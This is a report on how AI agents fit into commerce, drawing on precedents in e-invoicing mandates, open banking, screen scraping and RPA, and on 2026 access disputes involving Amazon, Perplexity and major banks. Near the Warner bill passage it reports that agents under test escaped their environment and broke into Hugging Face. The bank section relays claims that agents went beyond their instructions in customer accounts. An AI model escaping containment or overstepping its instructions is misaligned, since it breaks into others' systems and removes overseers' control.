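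Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so even without the exclusions they would seldom have paid for a firm's own ordering error. Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more for office work, because those policies cover mistakes in services to clients. With such an exclusion, an accounting firm whose agent files a client's tax return incorrectly could have no cover.

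Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy can cover losses if a system's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, but it may not pay for one bad order from an agent that is still 95% accurate, because the insurer expected some errors.

### Inside a firm, with a partner and with a stranger

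Legal doubt should delay AI agents least where they work inside one firm. If an agent puts an expense claim in the wrong account, the firm bears the loss and can correct the entry. But work that looks internal can still affect outsiders. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an American court let a case proceed on the claim that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The court didn't decide who was liable.

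Firms that already trade by EDI may need few legal changes to use AI agents. Under the gas industry's agreement, a valid code shows that the plant originated the order, whether a clerk, an ordinary program or an AI agent prepared it. The firms could still add a rule that no order over 2,000 hoses counts until a person confirms it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting modern terms for such agreements at the European Law Institute, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. With a standard form, each pair of firms would not have to draft its terms from scratch.

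A buyer and seller who have never traded have no such agreement, and the seller has no record of 1,000-hose orders that would make an order for 10,000 look odd. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that liability for an agent should fall on the developers or users who instruct it. According to the Free Press Journal, he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw. Until courts or legislatures decide who is liable, a cautious seller can ask for payment in advance or limit the size of an agent's order.

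An online marketplace could remove much of the doubt by setting rules that every buyer and seller accepts when they join. Two firms that had never dealt with each other could then trade without negotiating their own agreement. The guide to UNCITRAL's 2024 model law allows platform rules to determine whose action an automated order counts as, and mentions trading platforms that reverse erroneous transactions. But many marketplaces would need to adopt such rules before an agent could shop freely among them. A platform that promises to reverse mistakes also has to decide who pays when the goods have already shipped.

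## Regulation as a brake and as a driver

A government can write rules for every firm in the country, while a marketplace can write them only for the firms that join it. Government rules can permit a technology, as EU law did when it gave e-invoices the same legal standing as paper. They can restrict it, as Germany did by requiring a special signature on e-invoices but not on paper ones. They can also impose a mandate, which is a legal duty to adopt a technology or to give others access to it.

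E-invoices in Italy have met all three. EU law permitted them and the EU encouraged their use, but for years the law also attached conditions and let any buyer insist on paper. Italy could hardly force suppliers to send invoices that their customers were free to reject, so it had to ask the other member states for an exemption before its 2019 mandate could start. It has had to renew the exemption since, and the European Commission gives the end of 2027 as the current expiry date.

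### An Italian invoice, step by step

Italy uses the clearance model, in which every invoice passes through the tax authority's platform before it counts as issued. Suppose a hose maker in Turin sells 400 hoses to a factory in Bologna for €2,500. Value-added tax (VAT) at 22% adds €550, so the invoice comes to €3,050. The hose maker's software writes the invoice in the national format, adds a code for where the platform should deliver it, and sends it to the platform.

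The platform checks that the mandatory fields are present, both firms' tax numbers are valid, and the delivery code is filled in (Lotito Fedele, 2025, *Digital VAT Reporting in the EU*). If the invoice passes, the platform forwards the file to the factory and sends the hose maker a confirmation. The factory's software can then load the invoice without anyone typing it in.

If a tax number has a wrong digit, the platform rejects the file, and in law the hose maker has not issued an invoice. The same is true if it skips the platform and emails a PDF, according to OECD's *Electronic Invoicing in Italy*, a white paper from the Italian revenue agency. Without a valid invoice, the factory can't normally reclaim its €550, so it has its own reason to demand one. Nearly every small supplier in Italy has a customer who wants the tax back, so these demands reach far more suppliers than tax inspectors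 could ever visit.

The platform checks only the form of the invoice. If just 380 of the 400 hoses arrived, it would still pass the invoice for 400, and a clerk or an agent at the factory would have to catch the difference.

### From ministries to the smallest firms

Italy passed the law behind its first e-invoicing mandate in 2007, but the technical rules came only in 2013. Suppliers to central government had to send e-invoices from June 2014, and suppliers to all other public bodies from March 2015. Private firms could use the platform voluntarily from 2017. The mandate reached fuel sales in July 2018 and almost all other domestic sales in January 2019.

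The smallest businesses, those in a flat-rate tax scheme with turnover of up to €65,000, stayed exempt. The government lowered that limit to €25,000 in July 2022 and ended the exemption in January 2024. Italy took sixteen years from the first law to include the last group of firms, although the jump in 2019 was fast and people often cite the country as proof of how quickly a mandate can work.

The platform handled over two billion invoice files in 2020, according to the OECD paper. It rejected 1.60% of them, or about 32 million, down from 2.48% in 2019. Building the system for public bodies cost €2.5 million, and extending it to private trade cost another €1.2 million. Running it costs €20 million a year, or about one cent per invoice.

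Those sums leave out what firms spent on software and training. The revenue agency took on part of that cost by giving businesses free tools to write and send invoices, and free storage for fifteen years. That removed much of the fixed cost that had kept small suppliers out of EDI.

The tax results look good but are harder to interpret. The revenue agency says the system exposed €1.1 billion in undue VAT credits during 2019, and that VAT payments on domestic trade rose by 3.6%, or about €3.6 billion, between 2018 and 2019. The Italian economy grew by less than 2% in money terms that year, so growth alone doesn't explain the rise. But this is a before-and-after comparison by the agency that runs the platform, and other things may have changed. Lotito Fedele also credits split payment, under which the VAT on certain sales goes straight to the government instead of through the supplier. Italy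 had introduced split payment in 2015, so it explains the longer-term fall in unpaid VAT better than it explains the 2019 rise in payments.

Italy imposed its mandate to collect tax, and that motive matters for the comparison with AI agents. The EU Payment Observatory finds the same motive behind other countries' mandates. A government that loses billions in unpaid VAT will put up with complaints from small firms and a difficult launch, but it is much less likely to do so just to save those firms some clerical work.

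### Chile, and Europe after Italy

Chile tried persuasion for longer. Its tax authority let firms issue e-invoices from 2003, but they became compulsory only under a 2014 law, which started with the largest firms and reached the smallest rural ones in 2018. Chile also lets suppliers transfer e-invoices electronically to a finance company for immediate cash, which gives small suppliers a benefit that paper invoices couldn't easily offer.

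The EU's 2014 directive was much weaker than either mandate because it did not require anyone to send e-invoices. Its successor, the VAT in the Digital Age package, came into force in April 2025. From July 2030, firms will have to use e-invoices for sales to businesses in other EU countries and report each one to the tax authority. They will no longer need the buyer's consent. Countries with their own systems, including Italy, have until January 2035, twenty-one years after the first directive, to align them with the EU rules.

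Three more countries chose 2026 for their mandates. Belgium set a single start date, 1 January, for nearly all its VAT-registered businesses. They send invoices over Peppol, without going through a tax platform. The tax authority promised three months without fines for firms that had made a reasonable effort to prepare.

Poland chose a clearance platform and planned to start in July 2024, but the finance ministry found serious faults in the platform and postponed the launch. The largest firms had to use it from February 2026 and most others from April, with the very smallest due to follow in January 2027. France had also planned to start in July 2024. Its revised timetable required every firm to be able to receive e-invoices from September 2026 and the larger ones to send them, with small firms sending from September 2027. The French government also dropped its plan for a free public invoicing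 service and left the job to approved private platforms, so small French firms don't get the help that Italian ones did.

Poland's e-invoicing mandate started 19 months late and France's 26 months late. Poland will be the best test of what a mandate can do, because hardly any Polish firms sent e-invoices in 2023, whereas more than 40% of Italian firms already did in the year before Italy's general mandate.

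### Do mandates cause adoption?

The EU Payment Observatory grouped EU countries by whether they required suppliers to send e-invoices to government customers, then compared the share of all firms that sent any e-invoices in 2023. Countries with a full requirement were much more likely to have high adoption, but adoption rates overlapped a good deal between the groups.

| Duty on suppliers to government | Number of countries | Share of all firms sending e-invoices, 2023 |
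|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | Italy 97.5%, Finland close to all; Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal a fraction of that |
| Partial | 4 (Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands) | Varies |
| None | 10 | Hardly any in Poland and Bulgaria |

Some of this pattern probably reflects reverse causation. A government can more easily pass a mandate when its firms already have modern accounting software, so high adoption may come before the mandate. The measure also has a low threshold, since it counts a builder who sends one e-invoice a year to a village school because the law requires it.

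Finland is the main exception. It had no general mandate, but its law lets a buyer demand an e-invoice from a seller, so large companies could impose a kind of private mandate on their suppliers. Finnish respondents to the European Commission's evaluation gave most of the credit to those companies and to invoicing service providers. The observatory also mentions publicity campaigns and how digital a country's economy already is. Any of these could explain part of the gap between Finland and Portugal, which have the same kind of rule for government suppliers.

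Italy's own history is better evidence, because the comparison is within one country, before and after the general mandate. Four years after the mandate for government suppliers began, fewer than half of Italian firms sent e-invoices. Two years later, after the general mandate, nearly all did. Few other things could have changed the habits of half the country's firms so quickly.

### Two American mandates that fell short

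Before the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, American health insurers used about 400 formats for electronic claims. The act required the government to choose one standard for each common transaction, and most insurers had to accept the standards by October 2003. Doctors could keep using paper, but any transactions they sent electronically had to follow the standards.

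Twenty years later, two of those transactions differed widely in how often they were done electronically. CAQH, a non-profit group that tracks health-care paperwork, reported in its 2023 index that 98% of medical claims were fully electronic. Only 31% of prior authorisations were, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Many of the other requests went through insurers' websites, by phone or by fax.

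The same law covered both transactions, so it can't explain the difference. Doctors file claims to get paid, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, gave them two strong reasons to file electronically. It stopped accepting paper claims, except from small practices and in a few other cases, and it paid the remaining paper claims about two weeks later than electronic ones. Claims had also been moving off paper for years before HIPAA, so the law is not the only reason for the 98%.

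A request for prior authorisation usually needs supporting medical notes, and for more than twenty years after the act the government had no standard for attaching them. A doctor's office could send the request in the approved format but might still have to fax the notes. Insurers also had less reason to hurry, since they lose little when an approval is slow. In 2024 the government tried again with a rule that requires many insurers to offer an API for these requests from January 2027.

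FACNET, the US government's purchasing network, failed more completely. A 1994 law required federal agencies to move purchases of up to $100,000 onto a single EDI network. An agency would broadcast a request for, say, office chairs, and any registered supplier in the country could send back a price. As an incentive, agencies that connected could use simpler purchasing rules for larger orders.

Congress's auditors reported in 1997 that agencies had put only a tiny share of eligible purchases through the government's electronic purchasing network. The network was unreliable, and suppliers had to register and usually pay a private network company for the chance to bid. Officials could more easily put a small purchase on a government payment card, phone a few suppliers they knew or, by then, post a request on a website. Congress dropped the requirement to use the network that same year.

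Italy's mandate was harder to ignore than FACNET because a supplier who didn't comply had no valid invoice, while federal officials could still buy goods without using FACNET. FACNET also tied agencies to EDI just as the web was making it look outdated. Any mandate that names a technology carries this risk.

### Nine British banks and the American rule

Britain's competition authority made its 2017 open banking order hard to avoid. It named nine banks, made them pay for a body to write the common standard, and set a deadline of January 2018. Even so, it had to give five of the nine extra time, and the banks did not finish the last required items until 2024. The order covers both personal and small-business current accounts, so a small British firm can use open banking to check its balance or pay a supplier.

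The United States has had a law on the subject for longer. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial institutions to give customers their account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. The bureau finished those rules in October 2024, fourteen years later. Banks sued, and the bureau's new leadership decided to reconsider the rules.

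The largest banks, with over $250 billion in assets, were due to comply on 1 April 2026. That date passed with the rule in "legal limbo", according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026). In August the bureau sent a rewritten proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, which ended in early November, but the proposal has still not appeared. The public will have time to comment on it before the bureau can write a final version, so a new rule is unlikely to bind anyone before late 2027.

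The rewrite may not be drastic. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) expects it to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests and to keep most of the other duties. New York legislators have also introduced their own open banking bills, which could leave banks with different rules in different states.

Open banking in the United States continued during the legal dispute. American Banker notes that many large banks had already built the interfaces because their customers wanted them, and Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025) describes one bank settling terms privately. Data sharing was therefore possible without an order like Britain's, but the order gave British companies a single standard and a right to connect that banks couldn't withdraw. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Open Banking*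 still lists a lack of standardisation among the barriers in the United States.

### Why Pix spread so fast

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. By February 2022, about two-thirds of Brazilian adults had sent or received a payment with it, and in 2024 it carried more than 60 billion payments. That is roughly 25 payments per person a month, compared with less than one for open banking in Britain.

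Several things about Pix could explain this. The central bank built and ran the system, and required every bank with more than 500,000 active accounts to join. Individuals paid nothing. A sender needed only the recipient's phone number, email address or tax number, and a street vendor could take payments by printing a QR code. Because the big banks all joined at the start, the first user could already pay almost anyone with a bank account.

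Making a payment system free and compulsory for banks isn't enough to get people to use it. In 2019 Mexico's central bank launched CoDi, which was also free, used QR codes and was compulsory for most banks, but few Mexicans took it up.

One difference is what people had before. Mexicans could already send each other money quickly through an older system, and the British have had near-instant transfers since 2008, so CoDi and British open banking payments had to compete with something that worked. In Brazil, an ordinary electronic transfer went through only in banking hours and often carried a fee, so Pix was a great improvement from the first day. Pix also did more than CoDi, which dealt mainly with requests for payment and didn't at first let people send money to a phone number.

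Comparing monthly payments is a little unfair to Britain, because Pix includes the everyday transfers between friends that British people make without open banking. The pandemic also helped Pix, because people were avoiding cash when it launched. But a mandate still seems to work fastest when it removes the need to wait for others to adopt the technology and when users would have wanted it anyway.

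### The rules that slow agents down

No government requires firms in general to use AI agents, and tax collection gives governments no obvious reason to start. Existing mandates help agents indirectly. An Italian firm's agent receives nearly every domestic invoice as structured data, so it makes fewer reading errors, though the firm also has less need for an agent to read invoices.

Most of the rules that apply directly to agents are restrictions, and how much they matter depends on what the agent does. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include deciding whether a person gets a loan or a job interview. A firm using such a system has to keep its logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the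 latest for uses like these. An agent that matches invoices with delivery records isn't on the high-risk list, so the delay makes little difference to most accounts departments.

Banks face a stricter regime that predates language models. In 2011, American regulators told banks to document how each model works, have it tested by someone independent of its developers, and keep checking it in use. Britain's bank regulator introduced similar principles in 2024. This approach suits a credit-scoring formula that stays the same for years. But if a bank takes ten weeks to test an agent and the supplier replaces the underlying model every eight, the bank must either run an old version or use an untested one. It may also be unclear whether an agent that only sorts documents counts as a "model" in this sense, and a cautious bank will probably treat it as one.

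In American health care, a hospital needs a contract that meets HIPAA's privacy rules before an outside company's agent can handle patient records. Some rules also reserve particular decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. An insurer's agent there could still approve requests on its own, which allows a lot of automation because insurers approve most requests.

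Similarly, an agent can gather the documents and fill in an American tax return, but a paid preparer has to sign it and can face penalties for errors. Preparers also generally need a client's written consent before sending return data outside the country, including to an agent running on a foreign server. These rules don't prevent a firm from using agents for its own bookkeeping.

These restrictions mostly require that a person be involved or a record be kept at some point in the work. They are closer to the old signature rules for e-invoices than to a ban, and like those rules, they could remove much of the saving if the person has to redo the agent's work.

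### A right of access for agents

Agents may need a mandate more where another organisation can shut them out. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that major American banks began restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts in October 2026. The banks were worried about unauthorised transactions and security, according to *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026). Those worries are reasonable, but banks also have a commercial interest in keeping customers inside their own apps.

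Section 1033 would be only a partial answer even if the 2024 rule took effect, because it covers consumers' data and gives no rights to a company that wants an agent to pay suppliers from its business account.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, goes further. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presents the bill as a way to let trusted agents into the major online platforms. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), covers consumer services with more than 50 million American customers, including personal finance. It would require these services to let a customer's chosen agent act "on the same terms as a user", through an interface built for the purpose.

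The platform could still charge heavy users a fee in proportion to its costs and risks, and refuse an agent that failed its security standards. But it would have to report each refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could overrule it. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the FTC, keep records of what their agents do, and act in the customer's interest.

The draft's timetable looks optimistic. Platforms would have to publish their interface documentation within 120 days of enactment, but the government's technical standards would be due after 180 days and the FTC's full regulations after a year. Some platforms would have to describe an interface before they knew the standard for it. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the scheme's prerequisites, including privacy and security protections, are not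 yet in place.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill also leaves open who pays when an agent with valid permission does the wrong thing, and that compulsory access could give attackers more ways in. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Banks that want to keep agents out could cite this incident as a strong example of the risk.

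The bill is still with the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Warner or someone else would have to reintroduce it. If the same text became law in mid-2027, the FTC's regulations would be due in mid-2028, though judging by the history of section 1033, they could come much later.

Even then, it would do little for the car plant. The plant's agent might gain the right to shop on a giant retail site, if a business account there counts as a user's. But the brake-hose supplier has far fewer than 50 million customers, so it could keep refusing to let the agent see its stock.

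## Workarounds that needed no one's agreement

If the brake-hose supplier has a website where customers log in to check stock, the plant's agent may not need a special connection. It can log in with the purchasing clerk's account and read the stock level on the page. This is a workaround, meaning automation that uses a counterparty's existing documents or screens, so the counterparty doesn't have to change anything.

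Workarounds are the closest historical precedent for an AI agent that uses software as a person does. EDI, e-invoicing and open banking all required two organisations to agree, while a workaround lets one organisation act alone, at least until the other objects. Firms have long used text-recognition software to read PDF invoices, screen scraping to copy bank data, and robotic process automation (RPA) to imitate a clerk's clicks.

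### Reading invoices without the supplier's help

A scanned invoice is stored as a grid of dots, and text-recognition software works out which characters the dots form. Most emailed PDFs already contain text, so the software can skip that step, but it still has to find the total. For many years firms did this with templates. Someone at the plant marked where the hose supplier printed the invoice number and the total, and the software read the same places on every later invoice. If the software couldn't tell a smudged 5 from an S, a clerk checked it.

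PDFs spread faster than e-invoices. In Irish figures for 2023, firms were twice as likely to use electronic invoices that software couldn't reliably process, such as PDFs, as ones it could. The figures show how much there was for text-recognition software to read, but not how many firms had bought the software.

The wholesaler from the first section receives 1,000 invoices a month, and 60% of those that arrive as structured data go straight to payment. If every supplier sent e-invoices, that would be 600 a month. If they all sent PDFs instead, and 50 large suppliers accounted for 700 of them, the wholesaler could build a template for each of those 50. If the software then read 80% of the 700 without help, it would turn 560 into structured data, and 60% of those, or 336, would go straight to payment. That is 56% of the number under universal e-invoicing, without any supplier having to change.

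The other 300 invoices come from small suppliers that each send one or two a month, so few are worth a template, and template software stalled there. A language model removes most of that limit because it can read a layout without a template. But even perfect reading would only raise the number of the wholesaler's invoices that need neither a clerk nor an agent from 336 to 600, leaving 400 that still need one.

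### Screen scraping in the United States

In the late 1990s, American companies began using customers' passwords to collect their bank data. Specialists called aggregators, such as Yodlee and later Plaid, did this for many apps, so a start-up could reach thousands of banks through one supplier.

The budgeting app Mint had about 1.5 million users when Intuit bought it in 2009, two years after its launch. When Visa announced a plan to buy Plaid in January 2020, it said that one in four people with an American bank account had used Plaid. The CFPB later estimated that at least 100 million consumers had let another company see their account data. All of this happened before any American access rule took effect.

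A hundred million people is nearly two in five American adults. Britain's 18.81 million open banking connections would represent about a third of British adults if nobody had connected more than one bank brand. But the American figure includes anyone who has ever shared data, while the British one covers only connections used that month, so Britain may well be ahead. Britain also got there much sooner. Its open banking system reached its first million users in two years, though Britain has only a fifth of America's population. Some of those users had probably already used scraping-based apps, which would have helped.

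Screen scraping's advantage was that it let Americans see all their accounts in one place nearly two decades before Britain's regulated service opened.

Scraping did most of what the account-information half of open banking does, and it also helped with payments. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* explains that Venmo, Coinbase and Robinhood use bank data so that customers can send, receive and trade money. The German company Sofort went further from 2005, logging in with the customer's details and starting the transfer itself.

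Scraping relied on customers' passwords, which open the whole account, so they couldn't share only a balance. A connection could fail when the bank redesigned its login page or began texting customers a code. Scraping also couldn't reach anyone without an online login. Shah (2026), in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, criticises American open banking for still depending on usernames and passwords.

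### RPA: easy to start, hard to expand

RPA scripts imitate a person using existing software by repeating a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. A script at the plant might open a supplier's website each morning, click "Download invoices", copy each total and paste it into the accounting system. Neither the supplier nor the maker of the accounting system has to do anything.

By one measure, RPA spread far faster than EDI. The name became common only around 2012, and in a 2017 Deloitte survey, 53% of responding companies had started using it. But only 3% had reached 50 or more software robots. The 53% may be too high, because companies interested in RPA were probably more likely to answer, and the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one.

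RPA could save a lot where it suited the work. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a British mobile phone company with more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. The company reported a three-year return of 650% to 800%. Researchers tend to write up successes like this one, so most firms shouldn't expect returns this high.

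Reliable figures on failure are scarce. The most quoted figure comes from the consultancy EY, which wrote in 2016 that it had seen 30% to 50% of initial RPA projects fail. EY was describing its own experience, without a defined sample, and it sells help with such projects, so the figure is better treated as an informed guess than as a measured failure rate.

Maintenance is one likely reason so few companies expanded. Suppose a firm has 50 scripts that each use four programs, and each program's screens change twice a year in ways that break the script. The firm would have to make 400 repairs a year, which at four hours each would take 1,600 hours, most of one employee's working year. Each new script adds more repairs but tends to save less than the one before, because firms usually automate their highest-volume tasks first.

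RPA is also limited to work that follows fixed rules. A script can copy the 400 on the hose invoice into the accounts, but if the warehouse log shows 380, it can't resolve the mismatch unless someone has programmed that case.

### Whether workarounds delay the real thing

A workaround can speed up the full technology by proving that people want it. Sofort had customers enter their bank login details and one-time codes on its site, which German banks' terms forbade. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that these terms broke competition law. By then EU lawmakers, who could already see that people used Sofort's service, had adopted payment rules that gave companies like it a legal right to access customers' accounts.

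A workaround can also slow the technology's spread by removing most of the reason to switch. In the earlier example, EDI saved a firm $2 a document and cost $10,000 a year, so the firm broke even at 5,000 documents. If software that reads PDFs already saves the firm $1.20 of that $2, EDI saves only another 80 cents a document, and the break-even point rises to 12,500. A firm with 8,000 documents a year would have adopted EDI before it bought the PDF software, but not afterwards.

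Which effect is stronger may depend on whom the workaround burdens. Scraping loaded the banks' computers and gave other companies customers' passwords, so the banks had reason to offer something better. A supplier whose customer uses software to read its PDFs isn't burdened at all and may not even know. RPA burdens the firm that uses it, but it also lets that firm put off replacing an old system for another few years.

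Three cases are too few to establish this, and e-invoicing faced other obstacles, such as signature rules and fixed costs. Still, it would explain why American banks built APIs without a rule in force, while Italy needed a mandate to move its firms beyond PDF invoices.

### JPMorgan puts a price on access

A counterparty that notices a workaround can tolerate it, block it, charge for it or negotiate an official connection. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has done all four with the aggregators.

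Chase said in an undated announcement, *Plaid signs data agreement with JPMC*, that it wanted all aggregators to use its API and was blocking high-volume traffic from internet addresses it couldn't recognise. At the time, the API served 2.3 million customers, who could turn off any app's access. The agreement gave Plaid a more reliable connection and the bank some control over who was reading its customers' data.

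The data was typically free until 2025, when JPMorgan told the aggregators to start paying. The bank had received 1.89 billion requests from them that June, according to Banq's *Open Banking Data Access Fees*, and said that only about 13% came from something a customer was doing at the time. Most of the rest came from apps refreshing data in the background. JPMorgan could fairly say that serving these requests cost money, but the 13% figure is the bank's own, and background refreshes make a budgeting app more useful because its figures are up to date when the customer opens it.

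Plaid agreed in September 2025 to pay JPMorgan Chase for access to customer data. By mid-November, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya had also agreed to pay, and Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025) reports that the four companies made more than 95% of the data requests. The prices are secret, but American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* cites people familiar with the Plaid deal who put its fees at fractions of a cent per request.

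At June 2025's rate, JPMorgan would receive about 22.7 billion requests a year. At half a cent each, it would collect $113 million. Banq mentions a Forbes estimate that Plaid alone might owe $300 million a year under the prices first proposed, or 1.3 cents a request even if Plaid had made every request. Either the estimate was too high or the price fell sharply. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* supports the second explanation, reporting that the aggregators negotiated the prices down.

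Justin Schardin, an analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025), expected the deal to make other banks and aggregators more willing to accept paid access. The law could still change the terms. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have banned such fees, but the bureau is moving to lift the ban, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026). Experts predict that either the banks or the financial technology companies will sue, depending on how the new rule treats fees, according to interviews in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

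A price per request matters more for agents than for budgeting apps. At half a cent per request, an app that checks an account once a day costs 15 cents a month, while an agent that checks every hour costs $3.60 a month. A business can afford that, but a company offering free agents to millions of people would have to limit the checks or find someone to pay for them.

### What agents add to RPA

An agent that operates a website decides what to do based on what is on the screen at that moment. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, works this way. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the process from the court record. When the user asks for an item, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for where to go next.

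Suppose the hose supplier moves its "Download invoices" button into a menu and renames it "Billing documents". An RPA script that looks for the old button fails, and someone has to repair it. An agent can look for the most likely replacement and carry on. It can also handle websites that nobody has written a script for, including those of suppliers too small to justify writing one.

But the agent may guess wrong. If "Billing documents" holds quotations as well as invoices, the agent could download a quotation and enter it as a bill. The broken script would have done nothing, which is easy to notice. An agent also has to interpret every screen afresh, so it is usually slower than a script and costs more per transaction.

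A firm can avoid much of this by having an agent write and repair the scripts. In the example with 400 repairs a year, cutting each from four hours of work to half an hour of review would reduce the yearly total from 1,600 hours to 200. The scripts would still do the daily work, quickly and in the same way every time, and the agent could take over when one stopped.

Inside its own software, a firm can mostly make these choices alone. On someone else's website, it depends on the owner's tolerance.

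### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

The leading American case on this is between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon sued because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' password-protected accounts, at their request, without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The judge held that the customers' permission didn't matter if Amazon had refused access.

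The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The act applies to whoever enters a computer system without permission. The judges reasoned that this means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the customer is the one who enters Amazon's system. Perplexity's servers only exchange screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

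The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. In their view, an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon and left its ruling in place.

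The ruling gives agents only limited protection. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), points out that the ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. Courts might treat an agent differently if it acts more independently or if its maker's servers contact the website directly. That could matter for agents that run in a data centre instead of on the user's computer. Amazon can still sue for breach of contract.

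*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The case is back in the district court, so a final ruling could take a long time.

The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the site's conditions of use. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them.

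Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for a company that resells meals, but less convincing for a customer who already has an Amazon account and wants help using it. Still, Amazon has a commercial reason to object even to an agent that works perfectly, because a shop earns money from what customers see while they browse, and Amazon complained that agents bypass its personalised pages.

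### Why large banks refuse outside agents

JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, told investors on 13 October that the bank blocks some services that use customers' passwords to let AI agents move money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that the bank is working on a safer way to support agents. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) compares this stance to the bank's dispute with Plaid, which ended in a paid agreement.

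Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, names Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley among the other banks restricting agents. Her anonymous sources said banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, some of which appeared to go beyond their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, and Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its systems. The banks' more basic complaint, that they often can't tell an agent from the customer whose password it is using, is better supported, since a Truist executive had said the same about his own bank.

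The banks also have money at stake. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, argues that agents threaten banks' direct contact with their customers. He quotes an analyst who imagines an agent moving spare cash between banks for an extra 0.05 or 0.1 percentage points of interest. On $20,000, 0.1 points is worth $20 a year. Few people would switch banks for that, and banks profit when customers stay put, but an agent could move the money every week.

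A bank could have both motives. One worried only about safety would probably offer agents limited access once it had built the controls, and most banks are at least moving towards read-only access, according to Mills, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. In May 2026, OpenAI and Plaid announced a partnership that lets ChatGPT users connect their accounts to get financial advice.

Smaller banks may have more to gain by letting agents do more. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* contrasts them with JPMorgan and the other large banks. If customers come to care about agents as much as about a good app, competition could open some accounts to agents before the law does. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect disputes over access to reach the courts.

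### The official routes of 2026

Card companies have moved faster than the banks. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that Visa has partnered with OpenAI so that agents can pay with tokens in place of the customer's card number. Mastercard released Agent Pay for Machines with about 30 other companies. A small business could use it to have an agent buy a web address and pay for hosting within a budget. Coinbase and Robinhood, which hold customers' investments, let customers use their own agents to trade and pay.

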